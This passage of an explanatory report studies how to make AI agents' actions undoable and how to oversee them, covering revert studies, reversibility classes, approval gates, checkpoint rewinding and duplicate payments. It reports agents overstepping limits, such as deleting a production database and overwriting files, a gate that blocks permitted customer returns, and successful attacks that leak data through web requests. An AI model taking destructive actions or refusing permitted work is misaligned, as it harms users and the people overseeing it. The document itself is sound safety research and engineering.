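Some agents need to delete things, such as old test databases. A delay makes this much safer. Railway now waits 48 hours before it deletes anything, and Replit waits seven days before it permanently deletes a database that a user has removed. The delay should be longer than the time people take to notice that something is missing. PocketOS noticed at once because its customers' records vanished, but if an agent removes an archive that only the accountants use, nobody may miss it until the end of the quarter. The agent must also be unable to shorten the delay.

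Delaying deletions does not protect a database against bad changes to its data. If an agent sets the price of every kettle to £4, the host has no deletion to delay. The shop needs an earlier copy of the data that the agent cannot delete or overwrite.

Operators can check whether one credential could destroy every copy of their data by listing the credentials that can destroy each copy and looking for one that appears on every list. At PocketOS, the same token could delete the live volume and, according to Railway's documentation, its backups, but apparently not the off-site copies. Customers can get the same protection by sending backups to an account at another company, with a credential that can add files but not remove or replace them.

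The list should include the hosting company and the companies it depends on. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the data of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets. Google's copies in other regions did not help, but the fund had a backup with a third party. According to an update to the article, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account on 20 May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, and this took Railway's whole service offline.

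A person can also approve each command before the agent runs it, and the cost comparison from the first section shows when this is worthwhile. If an engineer costs £60 an hour and takes 20 seconds to read a command, each reading costs about 33p. For a file edit that would cost £5 to redo, reading is worthwhile only if it prevents a mistake more than once in 15 readings. For a command that could destroy £100,000 worth of data with no other copy, preventing one mistake in 300,000 readings is enough. If a protected backup reduces the loss to £2,000, the threshold is one in 6,000, so the engineer should still read any command that touches live data. But an engineer who has already approved hundreds of harmless edits will find it harder to read such a command carefully, so the shop should let the agent edit files freely and ask for approval only when a checkpoint could not undo the result.

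## Reverting AI-written code after other work depends on it

An engineer who notices an agent's mistake within a few minutes can usually revert it without losing anyone else's work. A month later, colleagues may have made dozens of further changes, some of which depend on the mistaken one. The seventh premise is that the operators can still separate the mistaken change from this later work.

A team can revert an AI-written change in two ways. It can reinstall the whole version from before the change, which restores code that once ran together but removes everything released since. Or it can remove only that change, which keeps the later work but produces a version nobody has run.

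### What a revert does to today's code

In version control, a commit is a recorded set of edits. According to the Git manual (2026), the revert command reverses the changes an earlier commit introduced and records the result as a new commit. Git applies the reversal to the current code rather than restoring the code as it was before the faulty commit.

If somebody has edited the same lines since the commit being reverted, Git reports a conflict and stops until a person resolves it. But Git compares only text, so edits in different files never conflict, even if one depends on the other.

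Suppose the kettle shop's pricing function returns pounds. In commit A, an agent changes it to return pence and updates all the code that uses it. A week later, in commit B, a colleague adds the loyalty scheme in a new file, with one point for each pound spent.

```
# Before commit A
def price(item): return item.pounds            # kettle: 40

# After commit A
def price(item): return item.pounds * 100      # kettle: 4000

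# Commit B, in another file
def points(item): return price(item) // 100    # kettle: 40
```

Then the shop finds that commit A slows down the checkout and reverts it. Git reverses A's edits in every file and reports no conflict. It doesn't change the loyalty file, because A didn't. Nothing crashes, and every price on the site is right. But the pricing function returns 40 again, so the loyalty function divides 40 by 100, drops the remainder, and gives the customer no points.

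An automated test that buys a kettle and expects 40 points would catch this before the revert goes live. But many tests replace other functions with stand-ins to run faster, and a test with a stand-in price of 4,000 would still pass. The shop could revert B as well, but its customers would then hold points they can't spend.

### How quickly later work piles up

Suppose each later change depends on the first with chance p, independently of the others. (This p is not the chance of a bad release from the first section.) The chance that the first change is still separable after n more is

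(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 2% and n is 35, this comes to about 49%. A team that makes 2 changes a day reaches 35 changes in three and a half working weeks, and a team that makes 20 a day reaches 35 in under two days.

| Working days before anybody notices the fault | Still separable at 2 changes a day | Still separable at 20 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 67% |
| 5 | 82% | 13% |
| 9 | 70% | 3% |
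| 20 | 45% | Less than 0.1% |

The formula is too simple, partly because some changes attract far more dependent work than others. If nothing ever depends on half the changes, such as new menu colours, and p is 4% for the rest, about 50% are still separable after 180 changes, instead of 3%. But almost all of those are changes like the menu colours, while the changes to prices and customer records can no longer be separated from later work.

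The faster team may also just be splitting the same work into smaller changes. If its 20 changes contain no more work than the slower team's 2, each is roughly a tenth as likely as one of the slower team's to depend on the first change, and after nine days the odds are about 70% for both teams. The formula also doesn't measure how much work a dependency takes to fix. Somebody could repair the loyalty function in ten minutes, unless other features now rely on it.

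Anthropic's figures illustrate how fast code can now accumulate. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports from the company's stock-market prospectus that its AI, Claude, wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) quotes the prospectus's statement that in the third quarter, engineers each contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

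The 45-fold figure is for the volume of code. If changes had stayed the same size, an engineer who used to make one every two days would now make 35 in about a day and a half. But Montoro notes that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution or give the share of Claude's code that goes live without human edits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that an earlier figure, eight times as many lines for the second quarter, was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". That caveat is less reassuring when it comes to reverting code, because long-winded code can depend on an earlier change just as useful code can.

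*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a smaller team working at a more ordinary pace. The five developers made 1,019 commits in four months, or about eight a day, and released to production 232 times in 126 days. At 2% per change, they would reach even odds in about four days. At least 29% of the commits involved an AI agent, and the true share is higher because only two of the five label such commits.

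One company's product began as an app that an agent built on Replit. In July 2026, the company imported the app as a single commit of about 241,000 lines. Nobody could usefully revert that commit, because the team has built everything since on top of it.

### How often maintainers revert agents' code

Most of the evidence comes from pull requests, proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review and merge into the shared code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests in popular public projects for 90 days. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared individual commits instead.

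| Agent | What the study followed | Revert rate for the agent | Revert rate for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Pull requests | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| Claude Code | Pull requests | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| Cursor | Pull requests | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | Pull requests | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Devin | Pull requests | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Aider | Commits | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| Claude Code | Commits | 1.1% | 1.6% |
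| OpenHands | Commits | 1.38% | 1.03% |

Only the Codex and Devin pull requests differ from human ones by more than chance would explain. The Claude Code figure is based on just 267 pull requests.

The two studies' revert rates for human-written code differ by a factor of seven or more, so their levels are not comparable. Kraishan looked for later commits to a pull request's most-changed file whose messages suggested a revert. Such a commit may reverse somebody else's change to the same file, which probably inflates the rates, particularly for busy files. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) matched each revert to the pull request it reversed and found 17 reverts within 30 days among 5,878 merged pull requests, or 0.3%. But only about 7% of those pull requests named a Claude model, so for most of them nobody can tell whether an agent wrote the code.

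The comparisons between agents and people are also shaky. Developers choose which jobs to give an agent, and may keep the risky ones for themselves. Claude Code's pull requests changed a median of 495 lines, compared with 52 for people's. Kraishan drew the human pull requests from 810 projects, but fewer than a third of the agents' pull requests came from those projects. Khosravani and Mockus identify agents by the traces they leave in commits, and some agents leave none, so their human group probably includes some agents' work. They suggest that OpenHands does worse because people often use it in new, experimental projects.

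Maintainers can also rewrite code without reverting it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects for at least five months. When each pull request counted equally, later commits had changed or deleted 34.5% of people's lines, 38.0% of Devin's, and 24.1% of those from agents that work under closer supervision, mainly Copilot and Codex. Within the same project, an agent's line was about 17% less likely than a person's to be modified at any given moment. When each line counted equally, so that a few huge pull requests dominated, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The study also attributes some human-written code to agents. In an audit of 325 of the agents' pull requests, the agent had made all the substantive changes in 67%.

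Because other researchers had reached different answers, the same team ran 88 versions of the analysis in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). These almost never showed supervised agents' code being modified sooner than people's. For Devin, 15 of the 22 comparisons across projects showed its code being modified sooner when every line counted as independent evidence. But one commit often changes many lines in the same project. After the team allowed for this, only 3 comparisons did, which is no more than shuffled labels would produce.

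Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed lines of code in 182 projects and found no significant difference in changes overall, but about 49% more bug-fixing changes to agents' code. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, the bug-fixing result depended on how they sorted commits by purpose.

On this evidence, agents' code is not obviously more disposable than people's. But the studies cover code that maintainers had decided to merge, often after revising it. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 717 pull requests by agents by hand and concluded that whether one is merged is, on its own, a poor measure of the agent, because reviewers' comments and repairs contribute to successful merges. However, *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agents' pull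 requests had no record of a human review. None of the revert rates above separates human-reviewed code from the rest.

A low revert rate also doesn't show that reverting works. Maintainers may leave a change in place because it is good, or because too much depends on it. Lines that survive for months may likewise be excellent or just hard to remove. To test the seventh premise, researchers would have to count attempted reverts and record how many broke something else, which none of these studies did.

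Even less is known about database migrations written by AI agents. A search found no studies of them, so we don't know how often they include a working rollback or how that rate compares with the rate for migrations written by people.

### Checks that don't require reading all the code

A team can still test whether it could roll back a release, even if nobody has read every line of the code. The failures in earlier sections suggest five checks to run before releasing.

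The most useful test is to run the old code on the new version's data. The shop copies its live system, runs a day of recorded orders through the new version, and uses each new feature, such as putting an order on hold. Then it starts the old version on the resulting data and compares its responses to ordinary requests with its earlier ones. The copy has to be realistic, because the five-developer team found that many defects in the version built on Replit appeared only under production load and with real data.

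If the release has a down-migration, the shop should test it on a copy as large as the live database. A program saves every row, migrates up and down, and compares each row with the original. It needs to check every row because a random sample of 1,000 would miss damage affecting one row in 10,000 about 90% of the time. The program should also take rows that the new code wrote and migrate them down and up again. The full-size copy also shows how long the script takes, since one that finishes in two seconds on test data might block the orders table for an hour. If the shop disguises customers' names in the copy, it should preserve unusual formats, such as one-word names.

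The rehearsal has to start from the exact version the team will install, as RBS learned with its last-minute patch. A team can calculate a fingerprint of the rehearsed files (a short code that changes if any file changes) and set its deployment tool to reject anything with a different fingerprint. Every late patch then requires another rehearsal, so rehearsals have to be automatic and fairly quick, or people will skip them when they are in a hurry.

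The shop should roll back code, settings and flags together. It can list the code version, settings and flag values for each release in a single file, and roll back by applying the previous file. The file has to cover the programs that set a flag as well as those that read it, because Knight restored only the program that read its flag. It should leave out settings that change for business reasons. If the sales tax rate changes on Monday and the shop rolls back on Tuesday, it still has to charge the new rate.

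Finally, each release needs a stated deadline for reverting it. The shop might set this at Friday at five, the first order going on hold, or eleven further changes, whichever comes first. Eleven is the most the formula above allows if p is 2% and the shop wants an 80% chance that the change is still separable. A team that makes 2 changes a day reaches that limit in just over a working week, and a team that makes 20 reaches it in about half a day. After the deadline, the plan should be to roll forward.

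The team can replace the assumed 2% with its own measurements. Every night a program can revert each recent change on a scratch copy and run the tests. If a trial revert fails, the team can no longer simply revert that change, even if the stated date hasn't passed. The results give a lower limit on the number of dependencies, since the tests may miss some, as with the loyalty points.

Full rollback rehearsals can similarly bound u, the chance that a revert fails or makes matters worse. After 100 realistic rehearsals without a failure, a team can be about 95% confident that u is below 3%. That limit is only just low enough to be reassuring, since a u of 4% cancelled the saving from not reading the code in the earlier example.

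### Whether the checks need the understanding they replace

Choosing these tests well seems to require the knowledge that the team hoped to do without. An engineer who doesn't know that orders can now go on hold won't put one on hold in the rehearsal. An agent can list the new features, but it may well leave out anything it overlooked while writing the code.

This objection is partly right, but a rollback can be easier to check than new behaviour because the old system supplies the correct answers. A reviewer has to know the shop's rules on discounts, tax and bundles to judge a new pricing routine, whereas a program can check a down-migration by comparing the restored rows with copies saved beforehand. It will report that the first name "Anna" and last name "Maria Lopez" came back as "Anna Maria" and "Lopez", even though it has no information about how names work. It will also find a dropped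 column that nobody mentioned, because it compares every column.

The reply is weaker for anything the old system never had. There is no earlier answer for how the old code should treat an order on hold, so a person has to decide. That decision is more about the shop's business than its code, and the warehouse manager may be better placed to make it than a programmer.

Being able to roll back a release also doesn't show that the new version is correct. The release that sold kettles for £4 would pass all five checks, because the old code can read the orders and every row is still intact after migrating forward and back.

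The checks also cost money. If they cost £40 per release, skipping a £200 reading saves only £160, and the £4,000 limit in the first section's example falls to £3,200. But the cost of comparing rows depends mainly on the size of the database, while the cost of reading grows with the size of the change. An engineer might as well read a 20-line change, but for 5,000 lines the checks are likely to be much cheaper than a careful reading.

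## Systems that try to make agents' actions undoable

A team can rehearse the rollback of a planned release, but it can't rehearse an agent's whole sequence of actions on a live system, because the agent chooses each action as it goes. In 2025 and 2026, researchers worked on this problem in the software between the agent and its tools. Some systems assess how reversible an action is before it runs, and others save what is needed to undo it afterwards.

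Work on making agents' actions undoable is still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that carry memories, permissions and unfinished jobs from one task to the next. Only 27 of them, about 6%, offered any form of rollback. That count includes reverting a fact in the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished job, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. The last kind was rarer still. The survey covers research, and not all of it, so commercial products may do better or worse.

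### Two scales of reversibility

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes, while *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five.

| How far an undo can go | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to undo | Idempotent (I): the action does not change the outside world | R0, no effect: no outside state changes |
| Exact restoration | Reversible (R): another action exactly undoes the effect | R1, restorable: a record of the earlier state exists, whoever acted can write it back, and nobody outside their control has seen the change |
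| An acceptable substitute | Compensable (K): no exact inverse exists, but a further action leaves an acceptable state | R2, compensable: a known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a limited, knowable cost |
| Uncertain | No separate class | R3, hard to recover: recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. Changes to access, passwords, availability or physical objects also belong here |
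| None | Irreversible (X): no compensation exists, or it costs too much | R4, irreversible: disclosure, permanent destruction, or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate |

Zhai and colleagues call the first class "idempotent", and their examples, such as reading a file or querying a database, show that they mean actions with nothing to undo. The name is confusing because the word normally covers any action that is safe to repeat, including one that changes something, such as switching a setting on.

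The two scales differ most in how they account for other people. Zhai and colleagues call an action reversible if an inverse exists. Waghmare and Sufi also ask whether the agent has permission to run the inverse without anyone's help, and whether an outsider has already seen, received or acted on the change.

Suppose the kettle shop asks an agent to launch its gift-wrapping service, and the launch takes six actions. Each action is classified below using the published definitions as they apply just before it runs.

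| Action | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read last week's orders | Idempotent | R0 |
| 2. Add an empty wrapping column to the live orders table | Reversible | R1 |
| 3. Order 2,000 sheets of paper, which the shop can cancel for £30 until five o'clock | Compensable | R2 |
| 4. Give the packing firm a login to the order system | Reversible | R3 |
| 5. Put the new checkout page on the live site | Compensable | R4 |
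| 6. E-mail 300 customers | Compensable | R4 |

Waghmare and Sufi rate action 4, giving the packing firm a login, above switching a setting on and off because it changes who has access. The shop can delete the login, but the firm could copy customers' addresses first. Zhai and colleagues list a sent e-mail as compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message later. A strict reading of this rule would include the new checkout page, although they admit that their line between deliberate disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance.

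The choice of scale matters because Waghmare and Sufi attach a suggested policy to each class. The agent may act alone at R0, and at R1 if it reports what it did. It needs permission or a pre-approved budget at R2 and permission for each action at R3, and it must never take an R4 action on its own initiative. Somebody at the shop would therefore have to approve at least three of the six actions. Requiring approval is sensible for the e-mail, but a team that deploys 20 times a day would probably find it too strict for the checkout page.

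Zhai and colleagues instead use their classes to decide how far an agent should go back when its user changes the instructions partway through a task. Their program finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. It returns to the point just before that action, reverses or compensates for everything done since, and plans the rest again. They tested this in 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 on planning an event, arranging travel, and publishing a report. The results were about as good as those from starting over, which threw away 14.6 times as many completed steps. All the tools were simulated and came with their classes already assigned, so the test doesn't show whether anybody can assign the classes correctly.

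They prove that this stopping point undoes the least, but only among methods that discard everything after the point they return to. If the shop's owner asks for red paper after the agent has finished all six actions, the earliest conflict is action 3. The program would then cancel the paper order, but it would also delete the packing firm's login, take down the checkout page and send 300 customers a needless correction. Replacing only the paper order would undo much less.

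They also propose a "reversibility ratio" for a task, which is the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible. The ratio doesn't depend on how often the agent uses each tool, so an agent with nine qualifying tools and one that sends e-mail scores 90% even if it sends 50 e-mails.

### When the class changes

The same action can move to another class within minutes. The shop can remove the wrapping column without losing data until the first customer chooses wrapping. The paper order is compensable until five o'clock, after which the shop owns 2,000 sheets of paper.

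Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated such changes with real tools on small invented files and databases. In one test, an agent committed code to Git, and the undo command moved the branch back by one commit. This worked in the ordinary case, but when a merge was in progress, the command lost Git's record of the unfinished merge. When a colleague had committed something after the agent did, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

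In another test, an agent created a database table, somebody else added a row, and the undo dropped the table. The new row was gone, but the database matched its starting state, so a check that only compared the two states would miss the loss. The better procedures in these experiments first checked for later work, then either preserved it or left the decision to a person. For example, restoring a whole file erased a colleague's new paragraph every time, whereas a merge removed the agent's edit and kept the paragraph. If the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, the merge stopped. Each test used only two to four sample files or databases, so the results show that these failures can happen but not how often.

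Earlier actions can also raise an action's class. Fetching a web page is normally R0, but the web address in the request can carry information out, so once an agent has read the shop's orders, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats a request to an unapproved address as R4. A saved copy can lower a change to a private file to R1 if the software confirms the copy exists before the agent acts, but it can't lower the class of a payment or a disclosure.

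A fixed label for each tool cannot capture all this, and even fixed labels are hard to agree on. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with the help of AI, rating 333 as R0 and more than half of the other 203 as R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. The new ratings matched the draft labels for only 75 of 148 tools. Another 67 were stricter, partly because of different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it.

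### Blocking what looks irreversible

An agent's software can refuse actions based on whether they can be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks for a way to undo a change before letting the agent make it. A person first writes a table showing which of the agent's tools can reverse which others, and under what conditions. When the agent proposes a change, the gate goes through the proposed steps in reverse order, looks up an inverse for each, and checks the conditions against the current records.

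Each inverse then receives a score between 0 and 1:

- An exact inverse scores w, the table author's confidence that it works.
- An inverse that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensation scores w(1 − l), where l stands for what the compensation fails to recover, such as a cancellation fee.
- A step that uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

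The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, so adding one e-mail to a plan of perfectly reversible steps brings the score to 0. The gate blocks anything below 0.80. If the shop sets w at 0.9 for cancelling the paper and l at 0.1, the order scores 0.81 and goes ahead. If it sets l at 0.2, the order scores 0.72 and the gate blocks it.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark in which another model plays the customer. They tested six models on airline, retail and telecoms tasks, attempting 150 runs for each combination of model and task type. The average task score improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations. The gate helped weaker models on airline tasks, raising the small model Qwen3-8B from 0.35 to 0.46. It lowered scores most in retail, where gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

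The blocked actions suggest why. In retail, the gate mostly stopped agents from processing returns and exchanges, because these have effects outside the system. But customers are often entitled to return what they bought, so a shop that refused every return because it could not be undone would lose customers and probably break the law.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding inverses. Kang and colleagues tried a version of the gate that accepted only exact inverses. The airline table contained none, so this version blocked nearly every change, yet it raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full gate in the same set of tests. Weak agents may do better when something stops them from changing bookings. The scores also don't measure how much harm the gate prevented. The gate never runs the inverse it finds, so a mistake in the table could let a damaging action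 through while the score stayed good.

A gate can ask a person for approval instead of refusing an action. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 2,158 agent runs to see where the software would have asked. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. The agent had succeeded in 770 of those 1,209 runs, but only 119 of the 770 would have finished without a question. At the 33p per approval estimated in the previous section, the questions would cost about 50p a run, so the delay and the strain on people's attention are probably bigger problems than the expense.

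A much simpler rule, asking before any action that changes something, would have interrupted 1,895 times, so the classes did not reduce the number of interruptions. They did improve protection against attacks. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. Their software would have asked before all 29 of those actions, and the simple rule before 18. The software would have asked before the other 11 only because it treats web requests as possible leaks.

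### Treating a task as a transaction

Another approach lets the agent act but prepares a way to reverse each step. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga, the chain of steps and compensations described earlier, to groups of AI agents. The software stores a compensation for every action, keeps a log that the agents can't alter, and records which actions depend on which. If a flight booking fails, it can cancel the hotel and train bookings that relied on the flight and replan only that part of the trip.

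Chang and Geng describe a travel-booking system but tested SagaLLM on four planning puzzles, in which nobody booked or cancelled anything. In one, friends have to collect each other from an airport before a wedding, and news of a traffic jam arrives at one o'clock. DeepSeek R1, working without SagaLLM, responded with a plan in which a driver called Pat left for the airport at 1:05, although under the original plan Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that gets past events wrong like this could easily compensate for the wrong action, so an unalterable log is valuable. But the results are mostly worked examples without success rates, and OpenAI's o1 also found a workable plan without SagaLLM. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how well the compensations would work.

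A compensation can be wrong even when the log is accurate. Suppose a model writes "cancel the booking for Lopez" as the compensation for a hotel room, and two guests are called Lopez. The mistake does no harm until a trip falls through, perhaps months later, and the software cancels the wrong room. A team can catch many such errors by first running each action and its compensation on a test account. Testing doesn't help if the other company doesn't allow the action to be reversed. In Chang and Geng's design, the compensation for a flight is to cancel it and pay any fee, but some tickets can't be cancelled even for a fee.

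*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs faults in cloud services and undoes failed repairs without using a model for the undo step. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it and a third attempts a repair, while the software records the state of whatever the repair changes. If the repair fails, an undo agent mechanically restores the recorded states, starting with the latest. The system is supposed to reject any command it can't reverse, or replace it with one it can, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

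The system decides whether a repair has worked by calculating the severity of the fault before and after:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines.

The system keeps the repair if the severity is no higher than before, and otherwise undoes it. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the severity goes from 15 to 22 and then to 11, so the repair stays. In another, it goes from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the undo agent returns it to 15. They prove that a completed or undone repair never leaves the severity above its starting level, provided every undo is exact. They acknowledge that exact undos are hard to guarantee when a repair affects an application's own data or outside services.

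The proof also doesn't cover severity during the repair, so the service can be much worse, or even switched off, until the undo finishes. And the formula counts only technical symptoms. A repair that mispriced kettles at £4 would raise no alert, so the system would keep it.

Undoing failed repairs helped a great deal in tests on simulated cloud services. Using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 problems in a benchmark called AIOpsLab, while the best competing agent solved 6. STRATUS solved only 3 when it could retry but not undo, and 2 when it could not retry. Failed repairs evidently left the system in a state from which the next attempt seldom succeeded. The benchmark is small, so each problem changes the success rate by nearly eight percentage points. STRATUS also solved 9 of 18 problems in a second benchmark, ITBench, but in eight of the problems it benefited from a quirk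 of the simulation, in which restarting a component made the fault disappear.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies the idea to data analysis. Its agent works in short cycles of exploring the data, running code and checking the result. Work that passes the check goes into the shared workspace. The agent discards a failed attempt, along with its memory of the intermediate steps, and retries up to twice.

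Sun and colleagues compared this agent with Claude Code on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks. With the same underlying model, Qwen3.5, their agent scored 74.6% and Claude Code 64.0%. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the gap shrank to about three points. On one group of tasks, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts could affect later work. The tests involved reading files and writing code, but no payments or messages. Sun and colleagues also want agents' tools to provide automatic compensation and log actions in advance, but they did not measure how well these would work.

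### Rewinding the agent with its files

A mistake can damage both the files an agent works on and its context, which is the text of instructions, actions and results that the model reads before each decision. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves both together at every decision. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The software restores both from that checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

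In one test, an agent had to repair an astronomy library and catalogue a set of images, including six deliberately damaged ones that had to stay unchanged. The agent finished the repair but then ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged images with valid ones. An agent that carried on from there could not recreate the originals. One that restarted from scratch each time failed in 26 attempts, because restarting undid the repair as well as the mistake. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before it ran the cataloguing program, kept the repair, and finished the task.

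This was one of 82 engineering tasks in MettleBench, which Zhuang and colleagues built from existing benchmarks. Using GPT-5.4, they compared AgentRewind with an agent that always continued from its current state, then removed AgentRewind's parts one at a time.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |
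| AgentRewind without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| AgentRewind without the note | 51.2% |

Rewinding the context but not the files was worse than not rewinding at all, because the agent then works from an outdated description of the files. The same mismatch occurred in the previous example, where an engineer rewound the conversation after an agent had dropped a database column.

Tasks like these probably favour rewinding, because many involve steps that the tools themselves can't undo, and the benchmark shows the agent which requirement it has failed. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers designed. AgentRewind completed 83.1% of the tasks there, compared with 78.7% for carrying on without rewinding.

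Rewinding also can't help if the agent makes the same bad decision again. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model read the records of 95 failed runs and judge what would have prevented each failure. The model judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs, but that in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. AgentRewind's note addresses this problem, which may be why removing it did so much damage. In a separate test, Zhuang and colleagues had the agent retry 50 stuck runs from the same point. It completed the task in 30% of them with AgentRewind and 8% without.

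AgentRewind restores only the project's folder and does not undo network requests or calls to other companies' services. *L3M* (2026) describes software for running agents that declares, for each kind of action, the most that an undo can achieve. It can undo a change to a file. For a local Git commit, it can restore the agent's own state, but others may already have seen the result. It can't undo sending code to another server.

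### Paying twice

Restoring an agent to a checkpoint can itself cause a fault, because the agent may repeat something it has already done. Suppose the kettle shop's agent saves a checkpoint at two o'clock. At five past, it pays a supplier £600 for wrapping paper. At twenty past, it finds that it has broken the checkout page and rewinds to two o'clock. In the restored context, paying the supplier is still the next job on the list, so the agent pays again. The supplier now has £1,200, even though the agent followed its instructions correctly given what it could see.

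Wang and colleagues warn that agents restored by current checkpoint systems can repeat payments in this way. AgentRewind avoids repeating actions from before the checkpoint because it restores their results from a log instead of running them again. But the payment at five past two came after the checkpoint. The agent might mention it in the note, but the note is meant for lessons about what to try next and may not list every payment.

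An agent can also pay twice without a rewind if the payment goes through but the reply is lost and the agent tries again. *UndoBench* (2026) uses this as an example of a fault that ordinary benchmarks miss. It pairs 36 business tasks with 36 faults to test whether an agent that can do a job can also recover when something fails partway through.

One remedy is an identifier that makes repeats harmless, like the booking reference in the travel site's cancellations. Ordinary programs often make this easy by resending exactly the same request. Wang and colleagues point out that a model writes the request afresh each time, so an identifier calculated from the request's text may not match. "£600 to Paper Supplies" and "£600.00 to Paper Supplies Ltd" would count as two payments. The shop can avoid this by taking the identifier from something fixed, such as its purchase order number, and having ordinary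 software attach it. This works only if the payment company supports identifiers.

The other remedy is a lasting log of everything the agent sent to the outside world. *ACRFence* (2026) describes a program that sits between the agent and its tools and records each irreversible call. After a restore, a small model compares any new call with the log. If the new call means the same as an earlier one, the program returns the recorded response instead of repeating the call, so the agent receives confirmation of the payment made at five past two. If the amount or the recipient differs, the program blocks the call, shows the earlier entry, and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch of work. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a related system, Crab, which also gives a restored agent saved responses so that it doesn't repeat completed actions.

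The log has to be stored outside whatever the checkpoint restores. If the shop kept it in the project folder, AgentRewind would restore it to its two o'clock state, and the record of the payment would be lost. As in AtomicFaaS, the software should also write each entry before it sends the request. It can then complete the entry when the reply arrives. If an entry stays incomplete, the software can check with the payment company before retrying the request.

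Comparing calls by meaning can also fail. If the shop owes the supplier £600 for a second delivery, the model may mistake the new payment for a repeat and return the old confirmation, and the supplier won't get paid. Including the purchase order number in every payment would help here too, because the two deliveries would have different numbers.

Preventing a second payment also doesn't establish whether the first was right. If the agent rewinds because it ordered the wrong paper, and then tries to pay a different supplier, *ACRFence*'s program would block the new payment and show the earlier one. Somebody then has to ask the first supplier to cancel the order. If it is already past five o'clock, it is too late to cancel, and the shop is left with 2,000 sheets of the wrong paper.
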